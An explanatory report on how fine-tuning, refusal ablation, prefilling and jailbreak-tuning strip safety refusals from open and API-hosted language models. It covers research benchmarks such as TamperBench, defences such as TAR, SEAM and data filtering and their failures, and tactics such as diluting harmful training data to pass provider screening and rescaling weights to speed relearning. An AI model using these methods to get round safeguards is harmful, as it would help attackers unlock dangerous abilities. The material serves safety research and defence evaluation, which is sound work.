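Compliance is a poor measure of what a model can do. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 for both compliance and capability in September. With its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a test set. In a separate test, it produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts.

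## Removing refusals and adding skills by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can remove refusals and, unlike refusal ablation, can also teach the model things it didn't know. Some companies have sold fine-tuning of closed models as a service, so researchers have tried similar attacks through guarded APIs as well as on downloaded weights.

### How fine-tuning changes the weights

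The trainer supplies requests paired with the desired answers. For each pair, the software calculates a loss, which is large when the model finds the desired answer unlikely:

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁; θ)

As before, x is the request and θ the weights, and yₜ is the token at position t of the desired answer. The software then uses the gradient of the loss to move each weight a small step in the direction that makes the answer more likely:

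new θ = θ − η × (gradient of the loss)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch. If the learning rate is too low or the training too short, the model keeps refusing. If the rate is too high, the model may lose other abilities. A failed attack can therefore succeed with a different learning rate or number of epochs.

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the model's weight matrices:

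W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. In an adapter of rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent as many. The software trains only these, which saves a lot of memory, and the owner can merge them into the model or share them as a small separate file. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA costs less and needs less data, but full fine-tuning can reach higher quality. A larger adapter can learn more complex tasks, but Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* says it needs more examples and longer training.

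### Why refusal is easier to change than knowledge

An adapter could in principle reproduce refusal ablation exactly. The ablation formula, W' = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW), equals W + BA with B = −r̂ and A = r̂ᵀW, so the change is an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. Such an adapter on each affected matrix could therefore have stopped most refusals in the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues edited, although training won't necessarily find that exact change.

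Refusal also depends heavily on the first few tokens of a response, and it works in much the same way across subjects. If a few examples teach a model to answer requests about fraud, it may also start answering requests about explosives. Knowledge doesn't transfer this way, since learning how one virus behaves doesn't make a model better at chemistry. To add a skill, the training data has to cover the subject itself, with enough variety for the model to handle new problems.

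*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can almost entirely remove refusals. The researchers varied the number of examples on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Ten question-and-answer pairs can't teach a model much biology or programming, so nearly everything useful in its later answers must come from its earlier training.

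### Accidental damage, deliberate removal and new skills

Developers often weaken a model's refusals unintentionally when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose, such as answering customers' questions. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instruction datasets, and both models then gave more harmful answers on average. Another team found the same effect after training a Llama 2 model on school mathematics.

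*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises several other early experiments, which removed refusals on purpose. Xianjun Yang and colleagues needed only 100 malicious examples to remove a model's safeguards while keeping its other abilities. Zhan and colleagues did the same to GPT-4 with 340 examples. Lermen and Rogers-Smith used LoRA on Llama 2 chat models with up to 70 billion weights and reduced refusals of unsafe instructions from 100 percent to about 1 percent. The models are now obsolete, but the experiments showed that removing refusals took few resources and didn't require retraining the whole network.

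To find the cause of the accidental damage, Fraser and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on questions from two public datasets, once with the human-written answers and once with answers the model had produced itself. Training on the model's own answers did much less harm. The loss of safety therefore seems to come mostly from the new content or format of the data, and much less from the training process itself.

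Raising a model's skill in a dangerous field takes more work than removing its refusals. The trainer needs good material on the subject, or tasks with results that software can check, such as whether a piece of code runs. They also need more computing power and enough expertise to tell whether the model has improved. OpenAI tried this on its gpt-oss models before releasing them, to estimate the worst that others could do. Removing refusals exposes abilities the model already has, while skill training can add abilities that no test of the original model would find. Leaving hacking data out of training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, protects against refusal removal but not necessarily against skill training.

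Almost all published comparisons of fine-tuning attacks concern refusals, and don't check whether the answers would work.

### TamperBench

Most of these comparisons used different attacks, models and scoring methods, so their results were hard to combine. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models under the same rules. Sixteen were base and chat versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

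The main safety measure was StrongREJECT, a benchmark in which a judging model marks each response to a harmful request. It records whether the model refused, and rates how specific and convincing the response is. With both ratings scaled from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

A refusal scores 0. A score of 0.8 could mean that the model answered 80 percent of requests, or that it answered all of them but slightly vaguely. The team measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

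An optimisation program tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model and an attack, or 7,560 trials in all. The team kept the combination with the highest harmfulness score among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value. Without that limit, the search can pick a model that complies with everything but is too damaged to be useful. For example, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent when the team maximised harmfulness alone.

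Three of the attacks were forms of jailbreak-tuning, in which the attacker adds the same kind of text to the harmful training examples and to later requests. The table gives the average harmfulness score over all 21 models for the six attacks that trained on harmful data.

| Attack | What the training examples contain | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | Harmful answers, plus text that sets helpfulness against refusal | 0.84 |
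| Full fine-tuning | Harmful answers | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Harmful answers | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor | Harmful answers, plus an arbitrary trigger | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Harmful answers in other languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a style instruction | Harmful answers, plus an innocent request about style | 0.76 |

LoRA was almost as effective as full fine-tuning, so an attacker loses little by choosing it to save computing resources. The seventh attack changed the model's internal activations while it ran, without any training, and had a milder effect on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The last two attacks, full and LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data, still raised harmfulness with little loss of ability.

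For every model, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had nearly identical worst-case scores, between 0.86 and 0.90. Differences among the rest were modest and followed no consistent pattern. Chat versions of Qwen3 resisted attacks slightly better than base versions. For the 4-billion-weight model, the average score under malicious attacks was 0.76 for the chat version and 0.84 for the base version. The chat versions of Llama 3 models scored higher than the base versions, with similar refusal rates, apparently because they wrote better answers.

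Larger models were not clearly better protected either. In a smaller trial with harmful LoRA training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version 0.83, while Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81. A larger model that complies may simply give more convincing answers.

Of the five hardened models, the one trained with TAR did best, with a worst-case score 0.12 below that of ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But before any attack it scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary model. Some of its answers were in the wrong format, but ignoring format raised its score only to 24 percent. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Four of them changed the average score under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others severely damaged the Llama models.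 TAR, the seventh, lowered the score only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 0.85 to 0.79.

Some defences helped against a weaker attack that used few training steps and little harmful data. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the score reached at least 0.82 with every tuned defence. A developer who tests a defence only against a weak attack could therefore report a large improvement that an attacker could erase by training for longer.

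The choice of judge also affects the ranking. With the main judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks both with and without a defence called CRL. A second judge, a small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT scores, gave 0.70 with CRL and 0.76 without it. It gave the TAR model only 0.41. With both judges, Qwen3's chat versions resisted attacks better than its base versions, so that result looks more reliable than small differences between defences.

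### How much results vary between runs

Training is partly random, so two people can use the same data and settings and end up with different models. A number called the random seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples and the starting values of an adapter. The models' answers also vary from one test to the next.

Fraser and colleagues measured both kinds of variation. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets, and also trained the Llama model on its own answers. They ran each of the six combinations with five different seeds and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each of five epochs, for a total of 150. They then tested each checkpoint on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and recorded the share it fulfilled.

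Fine-tuning on the human-written datasets made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained for four epochs on the same data fulfilled from 73 to 82 percent of requests, depending on the seed. Scores also changed when the team tested a single checkpoint five times, and usually varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. In one example, a model scolded the user for requesting abuse of Asian students, then wrote the abuse when asked again.

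A spread of 9 points over five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. If a researcher trains one model with a defence and one without, and scores for both vary this much, the two scores must differ by about 11 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. With five runs of each, a difference of about 5 points between the average scores is enough. Many claims about defences rest on one run of each model, where a gain of a few points is very weak evidence. The drop from about 100 percent refusals to 1 percent in the early Llama 2 experiments is far too large to be due to chance.

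Variation also matters when a benchmark reports the best of many attempts, as TamperBench does. Suppose 40 settings are equally effective and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 40 scores will be about 4 points above the true value on average. If the high score came from random variation in training, the attacker has a more harmful model and can keep it. The advantage will disappear in the next test if it came from the sampling of answers. Testing the winning checkpoint again on fresh answers would distinguish between these cases.

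It is unclear whether the 150 checkpoints were fine-tuned from instruction-tuned or base models. Fraser and colleagues describe the two original models as instruction-tuned, but the download links in their paper point to the base versions, which would have had little refusal training for fine-tuning to undo. If they used the base versions, that would affect their findings about variation less than their estimates of how much fine-tuning reduces safety.

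### Fine-tuning through a closed API

A company that sells fine-tuning lets customers upload examples, trains a private copy of the model on them, and serves that copy through the API. The customer never receives the weights. The company can screen the examples before training, test the finished model, and filter its answers.

*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes how FAR.AI jailbreak-tuned four models in early 2025. One was a 70-billion-parameter open model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The others were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, then the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered for fine-tuning. Before the attack, no model's harmfulness score exceeded 6 percent. Afterwards, all four scored above 80 percent and rarely refused. Another version of the open model looked more successful by score alone, at over 93 percent,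 but the researchers rejected it after reading its answers, because it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse.

The team also points out that a simple filter on the answers would have blocked these attacks on the closed models. The companies could have added that filter without retraining anything, so the results reflect the protections they had in place at the time.

The full study, published in July 2025, covered nine closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives gave the highest score on nearly every model. Training GPT-4o on harmful examples alone gave a score of about 0.35, and adding a harmless style instruction to the same examples at least doubled it. Murphy and colleagues don't know why the added text matters so much. They found that jailbreaks that worked better as ordinary prompts also tended to work better in training,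 so quick prompt tests might help a provider decide which attacks to defend against first.

Fine-tuning a closed model for the attack cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours, although GPT-4.1 took less than an hour in total. Fine-tuning an open-weight model took about 15 minutes on high-end chips. The models usually kept their general ability. Three of the four OpenAI models tested scored about the same as before on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, but GPT-4.1 mini got worse with every kind of fine-tuning.

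### What moderation of training data stopped

OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS) screened customers' training data, but Google's Vertex AI service did not. AWS ran the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude, according to its *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). The screening at both companies kept the team from uploading purely harmful data, and AWS's also rejected a dataset that OpenAI's had accepted. Both missed some datasets with a smaller share of harmful material, and the attacks eventually worked on both services.

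The tests on Google's models suggest how much the screening helped, because the team could train them on both diluted and purely harmful data. Pure data raised the harmfulness of Gemini 1.5 Flash by around 50 percentage points more than diluted data did, depending on the jailbreak. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the difference was only 10 to 20 points, probably because diluted data already brought it close to the maximum. Screening that forces attackers to dilute their data can therefore protect some models much more than others.

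When Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the harmless datasets that had made the open models less safe, the model became less harmful on average. The job log showed that OpenAI had tested the new model against its usage policies before releasing it to them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a check of this kind that covers 13 categories of harm. OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. The researchers couldn't tell whether this check, a hidden change to the training or a later filter explained the result. OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in the safety benchmark, and they finished the tests without those questions.

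The two results for GPT-4o mini are compatible, because OpenAI's measures could keep ordinary customers from weakening a model by accident and still fail to stop an attacker who designs data to evade them. A tester who tried only harmless data would have concluded that fine-tuning through the API was safe.

### Whether the results apply to services in late 2026

Most of the services in these tests have closed or are closing. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page says that the company stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026. On July 2 it cut off organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers won't be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, so a customer who removed a model's refusals in 2025 might still be able to use it.

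AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS moved the model to legacy status on March 10, 2026, which ended new fine-tuning jobs, and on September 10 withdrew it from the one region where customers could fine-tune it.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce general availability of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026. The 2025 tests covered much older Gemini models, on a service that didn't screen training data at the time. Their results are a good reason to run the same attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its refusal training and Google's safeguards may both have changed. The results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B still apply because the downloaded weights haven't changed.

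## Safeguards built to survive tampering

Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Researchers have tried two ways to make tampering harder. Some add protection to a finished model, either by training it to resist later harmful training or by suppressing its dangerous knowledge (unlearning). Others filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

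### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in which the developer repeatedly attacks a model and adjusts it to withstand the attack. The developer starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and repeats these steps:

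1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for several steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become.
3. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would make it safer, and apply that change to the original model.
4. In the same update, correct the original so that it still predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text stay close to what they were.

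The aim is to find weights θ that minimise:

λ₁ × (average of S(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × R(θ)

S measures how unsafe the model is after an attack, R measures how much ordinary ability it has lost before any attack, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them.

The choice of S mattered. When the team rewarded the model for making the attacker's loss as large as possible, the loss rose sharply over the first few steps of the attack and then quickly fell. For weapons-related knowledge, they got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for being uncertain about the next token, which eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

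Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks and report that it resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They assumed an attacker with limited computing power, who might fine-tune for 500 steps, and they excluded jailbreaks from their threat model.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Their method, SEAM, uses two gradients: g_h for the loss on harmful examples and g_b for the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker's training step changes the weights by −η × g_h, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on ordinary tasks then changes by about:

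−η × (g_b · g_h)

SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful answers and ordinary tasks point in roughly opposite directions, so a step that makes harmful answers more likely also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM also makes harmful answers less likely from the start, so the attacker needs more steps and damages the model more along the way. A third part of the training teaches the model to refuse.

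Wang and colleagues report that SEAM models stay harmless under weak attacks and become unusable under strong ones. But the formula describes only one small step from the released weights. After many steps, the gradients will have changed and may no longer oppose each other.

Unlearning methods change the model's activations. Circuit breaking trains small adapters that turn the activations from harmful text at right angles to their original direction and leave those from harmless text alone. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the activations from dangerous text towards a random direction. These methods can lower scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, but the effect often disappears quickly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breaking soon stopped working when they fine-tuned a model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not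 teach dangerous biology.

### Claimed resistance and outside tests

Designers often report that these defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones withstand only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from the units, because each step uses a batch of examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples. The rest probably comes from the choice of attack. Designers usually test a limited set of learning rates, datasets and training methods, while an outsider can look for the combination that the defence handles worst.

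Casper and colleagues add that defences which survive several rounds of fine-tuning usually greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. The TamperBench results for TAR followed this pattern.

Designers can respond by simulating stronger attacks during training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes one such defence, PATCHER, and tests it against attackers who know about it and change their training settings or loss function. PATCHER kept its advantage over other defences as the number of harmful training steps increased. The paper suggests adding simulated attackers with different learning rates and optimisers to cover more of what a real attacker might try. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode under continued training.

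### TAR and SEAM against ablation and prefilling

An attacker can also bypass a model's safeguards without fine-tuning it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested TAR and SEAM against refusal ablation, which erases the refusal direction from the weights, and prefilling, which supplies the first words of the answer. They trained their own versions of both defences on several small models and measured attack success on three sets of harmful requests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

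| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
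| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

Kuo and colleagues report that the attacks raised success rates from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent across model sizes and families. Ablation produced both the 16 percent figure, on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with TAR, and the 96 percent figure, on the SEAM model in the table.

These counts favor the attacker. For the 8-billion-weight model, the team tried 96 versions of the ablation, each editing one layer at one of three strengths, and counted a request as broken if any version worked. Ten versions chosen in advance on separate requests still reached about 85 percent of the full success rate on average. A single version chosen this way broke the SEAM model on 84 percent of requests from AdvBench and 58 percent from BeaverTails, but only 8 percent from HarmBench.

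Prefilling alone added little, but the team used the same generic opening for every request. Struppek and colleagues found that openings of this kind did far worse on recent models than the best openings they tried. The small increase therefore reflects the choice of opening more than how well the defences resist prefilling.

TAR's results are hard to interpret, although it looks stronger than SEAM in the table. The paper gives two different attack success rates on HarmBench after the full ablation search, 33 percent and 77 percent. On BeaverTails, the rate is 26 percent in the main experiment and 83 percent in a separate one. The TAR model also gave harmful answers to 29 percent of HarmBench requests with no attack. It scored 47.4 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 68.0 percent for the undefended model, so some of its apparent safety may come from being less capable.

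The separate experiment also tested fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.6 percent of the time on the undefended model, 73.4 percent with SEAM and 50.4 percent with TAR. SEAM gave little protection even against the type of attack it was designed for, at least in this version.

### Why a defence against one attack can miss another

The design of the two methods helps explain these results. TAR's formula averages over simulated fine-tuning attacks, so the training doesn't optimize for safety after other kinds of edits. SEAM depends on the attacker following the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, because that step damages the model's ordinary abilities. Ablation subtracts one direction without following that gradient, and the model can then use knowledge that neither defence removed.

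Kuo and colleagues tried to fix this with ART (abliteration-resistant tuning), which simulates ablation during training. ART cut the success rate of ablation on the 8-billion-weight Llama model from 99 to 65 percent, but fine-tuning still succeeded 76.8 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as before. Combining TAR and ART brought the rates down to 67 percent for ablation and 43 percent for fine-tuning. Simulating attacks during training helps, but it mainly protects against the kind of attack simulated, and these success rates are still high.

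*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found the same weakness in a different set of models. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, a Llama-3.2-1B model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its pretraining. Harmful responses increased substantially under two kinds of attack that need no training: a malicious system prompt combined with prefilling, and refusal ablation. The researchers recommend that developers test prompts, internal activations and weights before releasing a model.

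The SafeLM result suggests that not everything done in pretraining is equally durable. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between knowledge, such as how to grow a particular virus, and propensities, such as a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering can remove knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up a propensity from almost anywhere. In their attacks, models trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

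### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tested removing knowledge by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons but be otherwise normal.

The filter has two stages. The first is a simple search of every training document for key terms, which a separate language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms were kept. About 8 percent of the main training documents had two or more and went to the second stage, where a small classifier decided which ones were really about the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

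The team also trained a model on data from a stricter filter, which skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. This discards more harmless text, but it also removes any dangerous documents the classifier would have missed.

They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology related to weapons. The original test is easy to game because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance, and their performance on unrelated tests did not noticeably fall.

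The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the withheld subjects, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning much better than models protected by circuit breaking. They also resisted most other kinds of tampering better, except for an attack on internal activations in the multiple-choice test. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the biology knowledge.

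The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous text supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods can complement each other, but no defence or combination of defences survived fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

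How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the source without a model. A model might still help by combining many sources or working out what to look for next. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test comparing how well large models with and without knowledge of a field use retrieved material on complex tasks.

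The team also tried adding documents with false information about the withheld subjects, expecting this to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further. The false documents often raised the models' test scores instead, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with the subjects and better at guessing.

### How easily fine-tuning restores the missing knowledge

Later experiments give very different estimates of how long filtering holds up. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens, which can remove a medical passage and keep the rest of the page. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one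 seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as one treated with RMU, an unlearning method. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage over unlearning than O'Brien and colleagues found.

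Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made a similar comparison using models with about 1 billion weights. They also combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 normal training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model on that kind of text.

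| Protection | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Recovery took about 20 times as much training with suppression as with document filtering alone, and suppression's advantage grew with model size. But the 2.09 million tokens that recovery required are only about 0.01 percent of the text used to train the model.

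These figures and the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* appear contradictory because the experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted how much text a model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as a model trained on general educational web pages. A model can probably improve at this quickly by learning the style and vocabulary of medical papers. Answering specific questions takes facts, which a short text may not contain. In their tests of medical questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the document-filtered model at the end of the attack, though by then it matched the token-filtered one.

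Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenge the *Deep Ignorance* result more directly. They took the published filtered and unfiltered models and changed the weights without changing the function they compute. The attention step multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys, so multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves the products and the model's answers the same. But the model then learns at a different speed.

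A product of two weights shows why. Both 2 × 2 and 16 × 0.25 equal 4. The product's gradient with respect to each weight is the value of the other, so a small training step of size η raises the product by about η × (2² + 2²) = 8η for 2 × 2. For 16 × 0.25, the same step size raises it by about η × (16² + 0.25²), or 256η, which is 32 times as much.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each model on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps, three times with different random seeds. The table gives the average accuracy on the training questions and on questions held back for testing.

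| Model | Training questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rescaling takes one pass over the weights and needs no extra data. It closed the gap on the training questions and more than half of the gap on the held-back ones. Slowing down the unfiltered model made it look about as resistant as the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the biology text.

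This is good evidence that a slow fine-tuning attack doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. It is weaker evidence that filtering gives no protection, which the paper's introduction comes close to claiming. The held-back questions are the better test of knowledge, and the filtered model was still 6 points behind on them, although results varied by about 5 points between runs. The main comparison also compares a faster filtered model with an unfiltered model at its normal speed, while a real attacker could speed up both. The 293 steps are also a small fraction of the 10,000 in the original study. The paper's discussion is more cautious and says filtering can still be useful.

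With enough of the right data, an attacker can probably restore everything that filtering removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested this in models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A filtered model with 3 billion weights did clearly worse on viral proteins than an unfiltered one, but after it was trained on the withheld data, there was no measurable gap. Chatbots may behave differently, but the result makes sense because fine-tuning on the withheld data amounts to doing the training that the developer left out.

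### Filtering in gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering has had less effect in the large models that people use. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Eric Wallace and colleagues, which found that the filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They suggest that the results depend on how developers filter. Filtering seems to work better when it removes a whole scientific field than when it removes a narrow topic. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why filtering failed in any one case.

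*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from both the text and the reinforcement learning tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming skills. On the company's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the filtering.

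The filtered model therefore failed twice as many tasks, but it could still do most of them. The earlier Kimi K3 scored only 33.3 percent on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Even with filtering, the new model scored nearly 48 points higher. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7 percent, so the filtering left Moonshot's model slightly behind one that was already available.

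This may be partly because hacking and programming overlap. A model that can analyze software and carry out long tasks will find some flaws without being trained to hack. K3.1 Pro is also K3 with much more training, so if Moonshot filtered only the new data, the model may have kept any hacking ability K3 already had.

Moonshot compared the two versions without further fine-tuning, so its results don't show how much of the 9.5-point gap fine-tuning would close. The medical and protein experiments suggest that an attacker with suitable data could close it. It may be easier to train a model in hacking than in biology, because much security material is public and an attacker could have the model practise writing exploits, using automatic checks to reward it.

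### What it would have to cost an attacker

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. Anyone with the skill and equipment to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues say even attacks of thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

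Data could be a larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues had a ready-made collection of documents on sensitive biology from WMDP, whose creators reported spending over $200,000 on the whole project, including its tests. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a good fine-tuning dataset could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. They add that researchers don't yet know how the effort spent on a dataset relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

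Whether such a cost deters anyone depends on the alternatives. Let T₀ be the cost of getting the dangerous ability from an unprotected version of the model, T₁ the cost with the safeguard, and A the cost of the cheapest other way to get it. An attacker will choose the cheaper route, so the safeguard raises the cost by:

min(T₁, A) − min(T₀, A)

Suppose a safeguard raises the cost of tampering from $5 to $50,000. If another open-weight model offers the same ability for $200, the attacker will use that model, and the safeguard has added only $195 to the attacker's costs. If the next cheapest route costs $1 million, the safeguard has added $49,995, which would stop many individuals but not a well-funded group. The same safeguard can therefore be worth far more on the first open model with a dangerous ability than on the tenth.

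Attackers can also share their work. Once someone restores the missing knowledge and uploads the resulting model, as people already do with abliterated models, everyone else only has to download it. T₁ is then a barrier only until the first capable person publishes, so developers who worry mainly about novices still need to consider the resources of a skilled team.

The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure of the cost of defeating a safeguard. A more useful test would try a range of attacks, including ablation, prefilling and supplying the missing text in the prompt, and measure what an attacker would spend on data, computing and skilled labour for the cheapest one that worked. It would also check that the attacked model could do the dangerous task.

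## Measuring what a model can do once its safeguards are removed

Someone who gets past a model's safeguards gains only the abilities the model has or can learn through further training. Tests of the released model may not reveal those abilities, because a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0.0 because it declined to answer. The team then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above their estimate for human experts, which was about 20 percent.

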